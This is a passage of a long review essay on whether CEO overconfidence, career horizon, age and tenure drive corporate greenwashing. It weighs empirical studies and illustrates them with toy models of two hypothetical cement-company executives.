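If overconfident executives disclose less, it might seem that they can't be greenwashing more. But greenwashing scores measure a difference:

change in the gap = change in disclosure − change in performance

Suppose a cement company scores the industry average of 50 for both disclosure and performance, where one standard deviation is 10 points. Its greenwashing score, which is disclosure minus performance in standard deviations, is zero. An overconfident chief executive then takes over, and this overconfidence lowers disclosure to 49 and performance to 47. Disclosure has fallen by 0.1 standard deviations and performance by 0.3, so the greenwashing score rises to −0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.2 even though the company discloses less.

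These figures are invented, but *When Confidence Backfires* gives a rough estimate of the real fall in disclosure: 0.06 standard deviations. If that held generally, any fall in performance of more than 0.06 standard deviations would widen the gap. But one can't simply subtract an American or international estimate of performance from a Chinese estimate of disclosure, because the researchers measured overconfidence differently and studied different companies.

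If an overconfident executive instead improves performance by 0.1 and leaves disclosure unchanged, the gap narrows by 0.1. We would expect this if the electric kiln works and Pickard doesn't publicize it.

It therefore matters which part of the equation each study measures.

| Study | What it measures | Result under overconfident executives |
|---|---|---|
| *When Confidence Backfires* | Words (amount disclosed) | Less disclosure |
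| Arena and colleagues | Deeds (innovation) | More green innovation |
| Das and Saha | Deeds (emissions) | Slightly lower emissions |
| Kwabi and colleagues | Deeds (emissions) | Lower emissions, using an index of power |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Deeds (CSR ratings) | Lower ratings |
| Tang and colleagues | Deeds (CSR activities) | Fewer good deeds, more bad ones |
| Ogundipe and colleagues | Deeds (ESG performance) | Weaker performance |
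| Su and Sauerwald | Gap (tone against CSR performance) | Wider gap |

Words and deeds are harder to separate than the table suggests. A rating agency can only score what it can find out, so it may mark down a company that publishes little even if its kilns are clean. Some of what looks like neglect could therefore be a lack of disclosure.

The gap can also widen without anyone making an exaggerated claim. If Pickard's company says less than its competitors and does much less, its greenwashing score goes up. Delmas and Burbano wouldn't call that greenwashing if the company kept quiet about its record.

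Park, Byun and Choi (2019), in *Managerial overconfidence, corporate social responsibility activities, and financial constraints*, come close to measuring the gap between what executives say and what they do, though they didn't intend to. They used a computer to score the optimism of the section in which US managers discuss their company's results, and treated a high score as a sign of an overconfident chief executive. In data from 1994 to 2016, companies with more optimistic language did less CSR. This could equally mean that companies with optimistic reports do less, whether or not their chief executives are overconfident. The language was also about the business in general, not emissions.

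The most direct evidence against the view that overconfidence leads to greenwashing is a master's thesis from Louvain, *To what extent does the personality trait of CEOs influence greenwashing behaviours* (2026). It covers listed US companies from 2007 to 2022 and relates greenwashing to the chief executive's Big Five personality traits, narcissism and overconfidence. Of these seven traits, only overconfidence had a significant direct association with greenwashing. Contrary to the student's prediction, companies with more overconfident chief executives greenwashed less.

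The thesis hasn't been through a journal's peer review, and it tested seven traits at once. Even if none of them were related to greenwashing, seven independent tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. The surprising direction is mildly reassuring, because the student wasn't trying to confirm a prediction. But Su and Sauerwald found a wider gap in large US companies over an overlapping period, in a peer-reviewed study designed specifically to test overconfidence. Their result deserves more weight, at least for CSR as a whole. The thesis is a good reason to repeat the test with environmental data.

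### Why the studies disagree

Kreinhop (2026), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Social Responsibility*, found similarly mixed results across 62 studies. Some effects were positive and some were negative. Others were contingent on circumstances such as spare cash, or nonlinear, meaning that the effect of a little more confidence varied with how confident the CEO already was.

A nonlinear effect could lead careful studies to contradict each other. Suppose moderate confidence helps a chief executive push through a kiln conversion, while extreme confidence leads her to start more conversions than she can finish. A researcher who samples mostly timid executives would then find that confidence is good for the environment, while one who samples mostly extremely confident executives would find that it is bad. Das and Saha saw a hint of this when they split their sample. They estimated a larger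 reduction in emissions at moderate levels of optimism than at high ones, but the estimate for moderate optimism was too imprecise to rely on.

Kreinhop attributes the mixed results to differences in the companies' circumstances as well as in measurement. Researchers can also disagree about measurement when they are discussing the same data. *CEO Hubris and Firm Pollution* disputes both the measure of hubris and the interpretation of the regression in a 2020 study of hubris and pollution by Zhang, Ren and others.

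Most of the 62 studies infer overconfidence from company data and use a broad CSR score, so they provide little evidence of what executives think. Kreinhop wants researchers to separate the kinds of overconfidence, study specific outcomes instead of total scores, and examine what chief executives think about social responsibility. Rowe's options may show that he expects his company's shares to rise, but someone would have to ask him whether he thinks the company can reach net zero.

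## The case that executives with little time left prefer cheap, distant promises

An executive can also knowingly overstate her company's environmental plans. Suppose Pickard promises in 2026 that her company will reach net zero by 2050, knowing that it won't. If she retires at 65, in 2031, she will have enjoyed the praise for the promise, and one of her successors will have to explain the failure. Researchers who take this view expect executives with few years left in the job to spend less on cutting emissions and to prefer promises that fall due after they leave.

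### The horizon problem

The horizon problem is an executive's reluctance to pay now for benefits that will arrive after she leaves. If Pickard converts a kiln in 2027, the cost reduces that year's profits, which may shrink her bonus. The savings on fuel and carbon charges come over the next twenty years, mostly under other chief executives. A chief executive who expected to stay until 2045 would count most of those savings in favour of the conversion, whereas Pickard counts about four years of them.

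A promise, by contrast, costs almost nothing to announce and earns goodwill at once, while any embarrassment comes in the target year. Olynec (2022) quotes Karl Schmedders, a finance professor, who says that business leaders promising net zero by 2050 are leaving the work to "the successors of their successors". He links this to the "tragedy of the horizon", a phrase Mark Carney popularized for the mismatch between slow climate damage and leaders' short planning periods.

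Most of the evidence that departing executives put off investment concerns research and development. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu, in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, review it. Dechow and Sloan found in 1991 that chief executives spend less on research in their final years, though the effect is weaker among those who own more of the company's stock. That fits the horizon problem, because a shareholder can still profit from a good project after she retires. But companies about to change leaders may differ from others in ways that also affect research budgets. Aktas and colleagues dealt with this by looking at events that cut careers short unexpectedly, such as a serious illness, and found that research spending fell then too. (An ill executive may also have less energy for new projects, so the test isn't perfect.)

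Promises can earn immediate praise, but not from shareholders. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* links announcements of emissions targets to better press coverage and higher environmental ratings. However, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over the five days around each one, after adjusting for wider market movements. For a company worth $10 billion, that is about $24 million.

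Share prices fell more for companies with a more credible record, such as those that pay outsiders to check their emissions figures. Companies whose shares fell further also later cut emissions more. Investors seem to have marked down the companies they expected to spend money on their targets. If so, an executive who makes a promise investors don't believe can get the press coverage without much harm to the share price, which is roughly the condition for the horizon problem to arise.

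### A toy model of the choice of date

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much the target date matters. Suppose announcing a target gives Pickard praise worth 10 points now. If the company misses the target while she is still in post, she loses 30 points, and if she has left, she loses nothing. The company is certain to miss. Each year there is a 15% chance that she leaves, for whatever reason. With n years to go until the target date,

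expected penalty = 30 × (1 − 0.15)ⁿ

If the target is four years off, in 2030, she has a 52% chance of still being in the job, so the expected penalty is about 15.7 points. That is more than the praise is worth, so she makes no promise. If the target is 24 years off, in 2050, the chance is only 2% and the expected penalty is 0.6 points, so she makes the promise and comes out 9.4 points ahead. She gains from promising once the target is at least about seven years away.

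An executive with a 15% chance of leaving each year stays an average of 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 years. That is realistic for a large company. Canary Media's *Corporate net-zero climate goals* gives an average tenure of seven years for chief executives of larger S&P 500 companies.

Now suppose that Dennis Rowe's board is losing patience, and his chance of leaving is 30% a year.

| Target year | Pickard's expected penalty (15%) | Rowe's expected penalty (30%) | Difference |
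|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 2036 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 2050 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.6 |

The two executives make different choices about the 2030 promise, because Pickard would lose 5.7 points on balance by making it and Rowe would gain 2.8. Both make the 2050 promise, because both are almost certain to have left by then. A study of which chief executives promised net zero by 2050 should therefore find that career horizon makes hardly any difference. With these numbers, career horizon matters most for targets about four years away.

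In the model, harsher penalties would also do little to deter promises for 2050. The penalty would have to rise from 30 points to nearly 500 for Pickard's expected penalty to match the praise. Board Agenda's *Companies fail to credibly commit to net zero pledges* (2022) describes a proposal by three Oxford professors for "green pills", contracts that penalize a company if its managers break their emissions promises. Under the model's assumptions, such a contract would influence Pickard far more if it covered a 2030 milestone.

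So far we have assumed that the company will certainly miss its target. Suppose instead that each executive can guarantee meeting it by converting the kilns now, but would lose 8 points of bonus by doing so. For a 2030 target, Pickard does best by promising and converting, which leaves her 2 points ahead. Rowe does better by promising and not converting, because he keeps the praise and risks an expected penalty of only 7.2 points. For a 2050 target, neither of them converts the kilns.

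Of the announcements that Jiang and colleagues collected, 31% named 2030 and 26% named 2050, whereas in the model every executive free to name any date would choose 2050 or later. Perhaps companies get more praise for nearer targets, or investors insist on them, or some companies intend to meet their targets.

The constant chance of leaving is also a simplification. It suits dismissals and better job offers, but retirement is more predictable. If Pickard were sure to stay until 2031 and then leave, she would lose the full 30 points for missing a 2030 target but none for missing a 2032 target. The model also assumes that she stops caring on the day she leaves, which would be wrong if she cared about her legacy.

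### How many chief executives will serve before the target date

In 2021 the Financial Times used the tenures of past chief executives to estimate how many each of various companies would have before its net zero date. Most might have at least four, and LafargeHolcim, a cement maker, could have more than ten. A few short tenures can inflate that figure, though. Jan Jenisch, who ran LafargeHolcim at the time, had already served twice as long as his predecessor, who left after two years.

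Chief executives' ages also support this case. Griffith University's *Future generation boards* looks at 166 companies that together produce up to 80% of corporate industrial emissions, and gives the average age of a chief executive as 59. Someone who was 59 in 2022 will be 87 in 2050.

There are exceptions. Facebook had promised net zero by 2030, and Mark Zuckerberg, then 37, had already been chief executive for longer than the time left until that deadline. A founder like him may well still be in charge when the target is due, and be held accountable for it.

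The Financial Times also noticed that heavy polluters, in industries such as oil, aviation and cement, had generally chosen 2050, while companies with small carbon footprints had chosen earlier dates. This suggests a simpler explanation for distant promises, that some industries need longer to cut their emissions. Cement is hard to make without emissions, so Pickard's company might name 2050 whoever is in charge. To show that short horizons lead executives to choose distant dates, a researcher would at least have to compare companies in the same industry.

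### Decision horizon and greenwashing in China

Yu, Qiu and Qiao (2025) ran the closest test of the link between short horizons and greenwashing in *Managerial decision horizon and corporate greenwashing*. They studied listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021 and found more greenwashing where managers had shorter decision horizons. (This is a different Yu from the one whose greenwashing score subtracts performance from disclosure.)

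Liew, Li and Cao base their argument in *Hierarchy in green* on internal governance theory, which is about how the executives just below the chief executive restrain her. Pickard's head of production, for example, is 45 and hopes to succeed her. If he does, he will be running the company when any neglect of its kilns causes trouble, so he has a reason to press for the conversion. He also has some power to do so, because Pickard's results depend on his work. In a survey that Liew and colleagues cite, only 15% of chief executives and finance chiefs said the chief executive alone decides on investment.

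He might also say nothing. His bonus may depend on the same short-term profits as Pickard's, and flattering her could be the surest way to get her job. Liew and colleagues thought this could well happen in China, where subordinates tend to defer to their superiors. But among Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2020, they found more environmental innovation where subordinates had stronger incentives and more ability to influence the chief executive. The effect was larger under more opportunistic chief executives, as one would expect if subordinates were restraining them.

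Yu, Qiu and Qiao do not explain in their abstract how they measured decision horizon or greenwashing. Researchers in this field sometimes measure horizon as years to retirement, as Mekhaimer, Abakah and colleagues did in *Subordinate Executives' Horizon and Firm Policies*. Yu, Qiu and Qiao's abstract also gives no effect size, so shorter horizons might make a large difference to greenwashing or a barely noticeable one.

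The result held up in several checks. In one, Yu, Qiu and Qiao used an instrumental variable, one that should affect greenwashing only by changing managers' horizons. A change in the legal retirement age might qualify, since it alters how long executives expect to work but not how much their plants pollute. The value of this check depends on the instrument, which the abstract doesn't name. They also used a Heckman model, which corrects for the possibility that the companies in the sample are unusual.

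Yu, Qiu and Qiao identify lower environmental investment as one way that short horizons lead to greenwashing. Rowe does this in the toy model when he makes a promise and leaves the kilns unchanged. If they measured greenwashing as disclosure minus performance, lower spending alone could raise the score. Their finding would then be good evidence that managers with short horizons neglect environmental work, but weaker evidence that they make more environmental claims.

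The effect was stronger in companies that were short of money, and weaker in companies with more women among their executives or more site visits from investors. Site visits make sense as a restraint, because a visitor can see whether an electric kiln is running. But visitors can't check whether a company will reach net zero by 2050, so visits may do more to discourage false claims about the present than empty promises about the future.

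Another Chinese study, *Going green or greenwashing*, seems to contradict this one. It found that, among companies responding to the country's air quality monitoring network, those with younger executives were particularly prone to greenwash. Younger executives normally have longer horizons, so Yu, Qiu and Qiao's result would suggest the opposite. However, age is only a stand-in for horizon, and companies that have just come under closer monitoring may behave unusually. Both studies found that a shortage of money makes greenwashing worse.

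### Retirement and the next job

Kang (2016), in *Labor market evaluation versus legacy conservation*, asked whether chief executives nearing retirement try to boost short-term results or care more about their legacy. He found that companies' commitment to corporate social responsibility fell when chief executives retired. The fall was smaller when the executive retired at an older age or stayed on the company's board.

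Kang's explanation is that many retiring chief executives want seats on other companies' boards. If those boards judge candidates on recent profits, an executive who leaves at 62 and hopes for several directorships has a reason to make profits look good in her last few years. One who leaves at 70, or who already has a seat on her old company's board, has less reason to do so.

In the toy model, an executive neglects the future because she has no part in it, whereas in Kang's account she neglects her company's future because she is thinking about her next job. The usual estimate of career horizon will rank such executives in the wrong order, since it gives the 70-year-old the shorter horizon even though she has less reason to cut CSR. Joo and colleagues cite Kang to support both sides of the argument about retiring executives. At one point they describe the executives who cut back as those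 under weak pressure from the job market, which is the reverse of what his abstract reports.

Shackleton, Yao and Zuo (2024), in *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon*, also found better CSR performance at companies whose insiders had longer horizons. To test whether horizon was the cause, they used outside events that changed it, such as the rejection of a legal doctrine that lets a company stop an employee from joining a competitor if he would inevitably reveal its secrets. Without that doctrine, an executive can leave more easily and so has less reason to plan for the company's distant future. The link between horizon and CSR performance was stronger where insiders had long-term pay contracts and where companies were less likely to be taken over.

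Both studies concern CSR in general, and neither looks at whether companies' claims are true.

### The risk of dismissal

An executive's time can also run out because the board fires her. *CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance* (Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek, 2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studies this risk at 957 US companies from 2002 to 2019. It estimates each chief executive's yearly chance of being forced out, which averaged about 2%, from facts such as the company's share returns, the volatility of its industry and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. It then compares this risk with the company's environmental ratings and emissions.

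When the risk was one standard deviation higher, about three percentage points, the overall environmental score was 1.1 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100, and the environmental innovation score was 1.5 points lower, or 7% of its average. The larger effect on innovation fits the horizon problem, because research takes longest to produce results. When Cornelli and colleagues compared each company only with itself over time, the overall score fell by about 0.65 points on their printed figures, which they round up to 1.

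Those effects are small, but so is a change of three percentage points. In the toy model, that change would raise Pickard's yearly chance of leaving from 15% to 18% and lower her expected penalty for missing a 2030 target from 15.7 to 13.6.

The emissions results are more puzzling. Companies' direct emissions, such as those from their own kilns, did not change relative to sales. Emissions from the electricity they bought and from their suppliers and customers rose by about 4%. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that worried executives save money by moving polluting work to other companies. But if Pickard's company bought more of its clinker (the main ingredient of cement) and made less, one would expect its direct emissions to fall.

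Industry slumps could explain part of the pattern. A slump in cement makes the board more likely to fire Pickard and leaves less money for new kilns. Cornelli and colleagues partly address this by controlling for the company's own share returns and default risk, but an industry-wide slump could still affect both Pickard's job security and the money available for kilns.

They argue that executives at risk of dismissal focus on the short term, and they test this by counting references to the short term in companies' calls with investors. After they adjusted for these references, the link between dismissal risk and the overall environmental score fell by about 90%. This fall does not prove their argument, because the estimated effect of the references on the score is indistinguishable from zero. The adjusted calculation also drops several controls, including share returns and the chief executive's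 characteristics, which may account for most of the change.

Bonuses tied to ESG targets did not protect companies' scores. A one standard deviation rise in dismissal risk was associated with a drop of 1.2 points at companies with such bonuses and 1.1 points at those without. The drop in the innovation score was about twice as large at companies with the bonuses. Cornelli and colleagues note that these bonuses usually reward lower emissions or cleaner wastewater rather than research.

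The result on age fits the horizon problem least well. Companies with chief executives over 60 had environmental scores an estimated 1 point lower, about the same as for a one standard deviation rise in dismissal risk, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from 2.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the result doesn't show that approaching retirement is harmless.

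### Who chooses the distant date

Yu, Qiu and Qiao measured greenwashing, Kang and Shackleton and colleagues measured CSR, and Cornelli and colleagues measured environmental performance. Their findings offer some support for the idea that executives with little time left do less. But none of them reports the date of a promise as an outcome, so they don't test whether those executives choose later targets.

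Callery and Kim (2025), in *Trade-offs between Stakeholder Expectation and Attainment Pressures in Corporate Carbon Target Management*, followed the targets that companies around the world reported between 2010 and 2019. They found that companies often made a target look tougher while moving the deadline back. Suppose Pickard's company had promised to cut emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030, and then replaced this with a promise of 50% by 2040. The new number is bigger, but the required pace has dropped from 3 percentage points a year to 2.5. Companies that changed their targets this way also increased their near-term emissions by more than others did.

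These companies behaved much as the horizon problem predicts, but Callery and Kim attribute this to pressure on the company, regardless of who runs it, because outsiders want bigger targets while the company wants targets it can meet. According to their summary, *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, the practice was more common where long-term institutional investors held more shares and where shareholders had filed climate resolutions, and less common where the press watched the company's climate record closely. Testing whether the executive's horizon also matters would require checking whether companies move their deadlines back more often when the chief executive is close to leaving.

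LSE's *Corporate net zero targets* compares companies that adopted long-term net zero targets with companies that didn't. It finds little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts, but concludes that the targets are more than empty promises.

If distant promises suit departing executives as well as the toy model implies, older chief executives should be at least as likely as younger ones to make them. Researchers at Griffith University (2023) studied 1,810 companies, 39% of which had an emissions-reduction target. The share was about 45% for companies with chief executives aged 52 to 56, but 38% for those with chief executives aged 62 to 64. After the researchers allowed for industry, size and profitability, a company was about four percentage points less likely to have a target if its chief executive would be 85 or older by 2050. Companies with longer-serving chief executives were also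 less likely to have one. The researchers counted short-term and long-term targets together, so older executives may still favour distant dates when they do set targets.

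## The case that executives near retirement do more for the environment or promise less

Some researchers think that executives do more for the environment as they approach retirement, contrary to the horizon problem's assumption that they stop caring about the company's future once they leave. An executive who doesn't need to win another job is freer to spend on results that will outlast her tenure, and she may want to be remembered for them. There is also evidence that older chief executives make fewer environmental promises than younger ones, which counts against the expectation that they would be the most willing to make promises for 2050 that others will have to keep.

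### The wish to be remembered well

Joo and colleagues set out this legacy argument alongside the older view it challenges. A chief executive in mid-career who backs an unproven technology risks her reputation, and with it her chance of a better job. At 64 she has much less to lose, and her priorities may change too. Joo and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people with a longer past to look back on also look further into the future, and that people care more about the next generation near the end of their careers. In one set of experiments they cite, people more concerned about their legacy felt closer to future generations.

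They also cite Ben van Beurden, who invested heavily in renewable energy patents at Shell as he neared retirement age, and Chevron, whose patents shifted towards renewables late in Dave O'Reilly's time as chief executive. These examples are weak evidence, because nobody knows what a younger executive would have done at the same company in the same years.

The toy model of Pickard's choice can include a legacy motive. In the original version, she gained 10 points of praise for announcing a target and lost 30 if the company missed it while she was still in post, but lost nothing if she had left. Suppose instead that a failure after she leaves costs her a fraction λ of the 30 points, because she minds what people will say about her. With a 15% chance of leaving each year and n years to go until the target date,

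expected penalty = 30 × [0.85ⁿ + λ × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)]

If λ is zero, an empty promise for 2050 carries an expected penalty of only 0.6 points, as before. If λ is one half, the penalty is 15.3 points. If she can then guarantee success by converting the kilns, at a cost of 8 points of bonus, she makes the promise, converts them and ends up 2 points ahead. If the company will miss the target whatever she does, she makes no promise. The same motive can therefore lead an executive to do more or to promise less. It needn't be very strong, since with these numbers she converts the kilns once λ is above about a quarter and gives up promises the company can't keep once it is above about a third.

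A wish to be remembered well can also make an executive cautious. Dennis Rowe has fifteen years of results to protect, and an electric kiln that fails in his last year would damage that record. Researchers who expect departing executives to avoid risk often give this reason. The legacy argument only works if executives care more about building a new legacy than protecting their existing one.

### Power companies and oil companies

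Ortiz-de-Mandojana, Bansal and Aragón-Correa (2019), in *Older and wiser*, argue that the usual prediction about departing executives is based on decisions that benefit only the company, and may not hold for investments that benefit society. They expected executives to take a longer view, and so invest more in environmental technology, when they had a shorter career horizon, a longer tenure, a larger shareholding or less short-term pay. Their data, 150 observations of investor-owned American electricity generators over three years, covered about 64% of the industry and supported three of the four predictions. Joo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that executives with shorter horizons invest more.

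That is a small sample, with about 50 observations a year. Three years is also too short to watch many people approach retirement, so the result must come largely from comparing companies with older chief executives to companies with younger ones. The numbers would look the same if the generators with the biggest wind programmes happened to have older chief executives. Electricity may also be a special case, because power stations run for decades and anyone who orders one has to plan beyond her own retirement.

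A 2017 study by Cho and Kim found the reverse, that chief executives with shorter horizons produced fewer breakthrough innovations. Joo and colleagues suggest that each study caught part of a curve. They looked at 105 American oil and gas companies from 2003 to 2017 and compared two kinds of patent. Renewable energy patents stood for radical innovation, which is risky and slow to pay. Patents for reducing pollution from fossil fuels, such as ways of detecting leaks, stood for the safer kind. For each company and year they calculated

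innovation score = (renewable − pollution-reduction) ÷ (renewable + pollution-reduction)

The score runs from −1, when all of these patents are for reducing pollution, to 1, when all are for renewables. It showed no linear relationship with career horizon, but a U-shaped curve fitted the data well. Companies' patents favoured renewables most when the chief executive had a very long or very short time left before retirement.

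An executive of 40, at the long end of the curve, can expect to still be working when a risky investment pays off. In mid-career she needs quick successes to satisfy shareholders and attract other employers, so her company moves towards the safer patents. Near retirement she feels less of that pressure and cares more about her legacy, and the company moves back towards renewables. The curve was flatter where long-term investors held more of the shares, which fits the idea that pressure for quick results causes the dip in the middle.

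Joo and colleagues count the years left until age 70, so in their data Pickard, at 60, would have ten years left instead of five. Their coefficients are so heavily rounded that one can work out only that the curve reaches its lowest point somewhere below age 64, and Pickard could be on either side of it.

The size of the effect is unclear. Joo and colleagues report that moving from the average horizon to the shortest multiplies the tendency towards radical innovation by 3.16, and moving to the longest multiplies it by 7.24. However, the average score is almost exactly zero, so multiples of it are hard to interpret. If the figures are meaningful, they suggest that the youngest executives favour renewables more than the oldest do.

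The score can also rise without more renewable research. Suppose an oil company files three renewable patents and seven for reducing pollution, which gives a score of −0.4. If it files three of each the next year, the score rises to zero, even though the company has done no more work on renewables and less on reducing pollution. Even real growth in renewable patents would fall short of the legacy described in the argument, since a company can patent a turbine and never build it.

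*The Greyer the Greener* gives the legacy argument more straightforward support. In twelve years of data on Chinese listed companies, older chief executives promoted more green innovation than younger ones, and the difference was larger at companies with high media visibility. This is consistent with executives wanting to be remembered for their innovations, since people have to hear about them first, but it could also reflect a simple desire for publicity.

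### A peak in the mid-fifties

Cabreros and colleagues found a curve of the opposite shape in 7,982 annual observations from Europe between 2007 and 2021. ESG scores rose with the chief executive's age until about 53 and then fell. The environmental score peaked at about 56 and the social score at about 58. The governance score showed no such pattern.

They attribute the peak to two motives that raise ESG scores. A young executive wants a good reputation to help her get her next job, but this career concern fades with age while her concern for her legacy grows. Until her early fifties, her legacy concern grows faster than her career concern fades, so scores rise. After that, her career concern fades faster than her legacy concern grows, so they fall.

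Cabreros and colleagues inferred both motives from the curve rather than measuring them. Whether the two motives together produce a hump or a dip depends on how fast each changes with age, so under different assumptions the same explanation would produce the U shape that Joo and colleagues found. The two curves also may not conflict. A 55-year-old executive who avoids risky renewable research and concentrates on detecting leaks could score low on Joo and colleagues' measure but high with a rating agency.

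The European curve is also very flat. Using the published coefficients and turning point, one can work out how far the environmental score falls after its peak:

fall from peak = 0.00137 × (age − 56.5)²

Between similar companies, the difference is about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10 for a chief executive of 65, and less than 0.02 for Pickard, at 60. A change in how the agency rates recycling could have a much larger effect. These differences offer little evidence that companies should worry about executives near retirement or seek them out.

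### Older vice chancellors and greener annual reports

Roberts and colleagues studied British universities from 2018 to 2022, using 523 annual observations. As they had predicted, universities whose vice chancellors were closer to 70 had higher sustainability scores.

The study's weakness is its measure of sustainability, a computer count of the words in each university's annual report that relate to environmental, social and governance matters. The average report had 484. A vice chancellor ten years older was associated with about 38 more, only about four of them environmental. A university could add 38 words in a single paragraph without burning any less gas.

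The link also appeared only in reports with a lot of boilerplate, meaning stock phrases that many universities use, and was close to zero in the others. That looks more like padding than commitment by leaders late in their careers, and it could just as well support the view that leaders with little time left prefer talk to action. The link looked stronger in reports with more statements about the future, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

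Roberts and colleagues also tried a better measure, the score Times Higher Education gives universities for their contribution to sustainable development. Universities with older vice chancellors scored higher on this too, though the result narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Although weak, this is the most useful evidence in the study.

### Older executives set fewer targets

Nick Barter and Akihiro Omura, of Griffith University, come closer to testing who makes promises. In their study of 1,810 companies, a company was about four percentage points less likely to have an emissions target if its chief executive would be 85 or older by 2050. They chose 85 as a rough life expectancy because they wanted to test whether executives who probably won't live to see 2050 behave differently.

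The test more or less compares the older half of the sample's chief executives with the younger half. When the ages were collected, in October 2022, anyone who would reach 85 by 2050 was already about 57 or older, and the average chief executive in the sample was 56. Pickard, who will be 84 in 2050, would fall in the younger group. The effect is modest. For comparison, by the same estimates, doubling a company's assets makes it about 7 percentage points more likely to have a target.

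Barter and Omura used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction and so halve the p-value. This is acceptable when researchers commit to a direction in advance. Barter and Omura did expect older executives to set fewer targets, but they explain that they switched to one-tailed tests after seeing their first results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The switch hardly matters here, because the p-value for executives who would reach 85 was already 0.01 in the first results, where the p-values appear to be two-tailed.

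The definition of a target matters more. The database doesn't separate short-term goals from long-term ones, and it counts goals for any kind of emission to land, air or water. If Pickard's company had promised to cut the dust from one plant by next year, it would count as having a target, and so would a company that had promised net zero by 2050.

The youngest executives don't fit the explanation either. Only 30% of companies with chief executives under 46 had a target, against about 45% for those in their early to mid-fifties and 25% for those over 66. Cabreros and colleagues found much the same hump in ESG scores. Executives under 46 have the most time left and will probably live to see 2050, so neither the horizon problem nor the fear of death can explain why their companies promise so little. Younger executives may simply run smaller and newer companies, which were less likely to have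 targets whatever the chief executive's age.

A smaller comparison from Griffith University covers net-zero policies at companies on the Climate Action 100+ list of heavy emitters, with ages for 150 of their chief executives. Only 42% of the companies had a policy of reaching net zero by 2050. Their chief executives were 58 on average, compared with 59.9 at the companies without one, a statistically significant difference.

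The same article puts the chance of having such a policy at 67% if the chief executive is likely to be alive in 2050 and 45% if not. These can't be simple shares of the same companies, because no weighted average of 67% and 45% equals 42%. They may be estimates from a model that adjusts for other factors. The 1.9-year gap is safer to rely on, and it is in the same direction as the larger study's result.

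### What the missing promises mean

In the original toy model, the time an executive has left hardly affects whether she promises net zero by 2050. The Griffith results suggest that it has some effect, and that executives with less time left are less likely to make such promises, contrary to the view that having little time left makes distant promises attractive.

The legacy motive would account for this if older executives refuse to make promises that their successors can't keep. Another possible explanation is that praise is worth more to someone looking for another job, whereas the model gives every executive 10 points of it. An executive about to retire may not think the praise is worth a day of meetings. *Too Old to Bother* (2026) found something similar in French listed companies from 2006 to 2023. Companies with older chief executives engaged less with stakeholders, such as employees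 and local communities. The study attributes this to conservatism, short horizons and a dislike of risk.

Omura, in *Corporate Climate Policy and CEO Age*, gives similar reasons for the missing targets: older people avoid risk and won't see much of the future. He also found that the link with age was weaker at companies with influential younger executives. Pickard's 45-year-old head of production, who hopes to succeed her, might want a target even if she doesn't.

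None of this shows that age itself is responsible. A chief executive who was 64 in 2022 was closer to retirement than one who was 50, but she had also left school in the 1970s, before most people had heard of global warming. Yuyang Zhang found in *The Effect of CEO Climate Awareness on Corporate Emissions* that companies emitted less carbon for their size when the chief executive had lived through extreme weather in her formative years at a time when information about climate change was available. If upbringing rather than career horizon explains the Griffith results, the gap will close as today's younger executives grow old.

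Longer runs of data don't solve this problem, because

age = current year − year of birth

Once a researcher controls for the year, as Cabreros and colleagues did, age and generation carry exactly the same information. Joo and colleagues checked their result with instrumental variables, but two of these were consumer prices and average body mass in the year the executive was born. Both depend on birth year, so they can't separate the effect of a short career horizon from that of an older generation's attitudes. Separating the two would require something that changes the horizon of people born in the same year, like the sudden illnesses that other researchers used to study research budgets.

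The kind of company could also matter. Barter and Omura adjusted for industry but apparently not for country. In the Climate Action 100+ comparison, European companies with a net zero policy had chief executives about two years younger than those in the rest of the world. If European investors and regulators push companies to set targets, and European boards also tend to appoint younger people, older executives will seem to promise less because of where they work rather than their age. A board that has already decided on a climate plan may also pick a younger chief executive to carry it out.

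Board Agenda's *Greater board diversity drives company climate action* (2021) describes research in which over half of the global companies studied had made some commitment to net zero by 2050, but only 4% had published spending plans to match. Counting targets therefore largely measures what companies announce rather than what they plan to do. If older executives mostly leave out promises that have no plan behind them, promising less would be to their credit.

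Barter and Omura's later work doesn't encourage that reading. Griffith University's *BTTF3 the ESG instalment* reports that, among about 2,000 companies, those with older chief executives had lower ESG scores, particularly on the environmental and social parts. If older executives were making fewer promises and keeping more of them, one would expect their companies to score at least as well. (A rating that gives credit for having a target would mark them down for the missing promise itself, so the two findings may overlap.)

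Executives near retirement could also promise less and still greenwash more. Yu, Qiu and Qiao's finding that managers with short horizons greenwash more could be consistent with the Griffith results if executives near retirement promise a little less than younger ones but do much less. To test this, researchers would have to check whether, among companies with targets, those with older chief executives are more or less likely to have set aside the money to meet them.

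## Whether long tenure makes environmental claims less reliable

Executives near retirement have often held the post for many years, so the effect of time served is easy to mistake for the effect of time left. Joan Pickard and Dennis Rowe are both 60, but she has just taken over her company and he has run his for fifteen years. Two common accounts of how those fifteen years might matter both imply that Rowe's company will do less for the environment, but they differ on whose claims an investor should doubt.

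### A reputation to build, or a job that is safe

On the first account, nobody yet knows how good Pickard is, so she wants to show that she is capable. The most convincing way is to do something a weaker executive would find hard to copy, such as converting a kiln on time. Publishing detailed emissions figures would also work, because a badly run company would have to publish bad ones. A promise for 2050 is a poor signal, since anyone can make one, but she may try it anyway. Rowe gains less from any of this because investors can already judge him on fifteen years of results. On this account, newcomers do more and announce more, and some of their announcements may be for show.

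The second account is entrenchment, meaning that the board would find it hard to remove an executive. Over fifteen years, Rowe has promoted many of the people around him and come to know the plants better than any director does. He could put off buying dust filters, and leave the resulting breach out of the annual report, with little risk to his job. He also has more reason than Pickard to hide old failures, because they are his own. On this account, a long-serving executive's claims deserve more doubt.

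### Newcomers do more and report more

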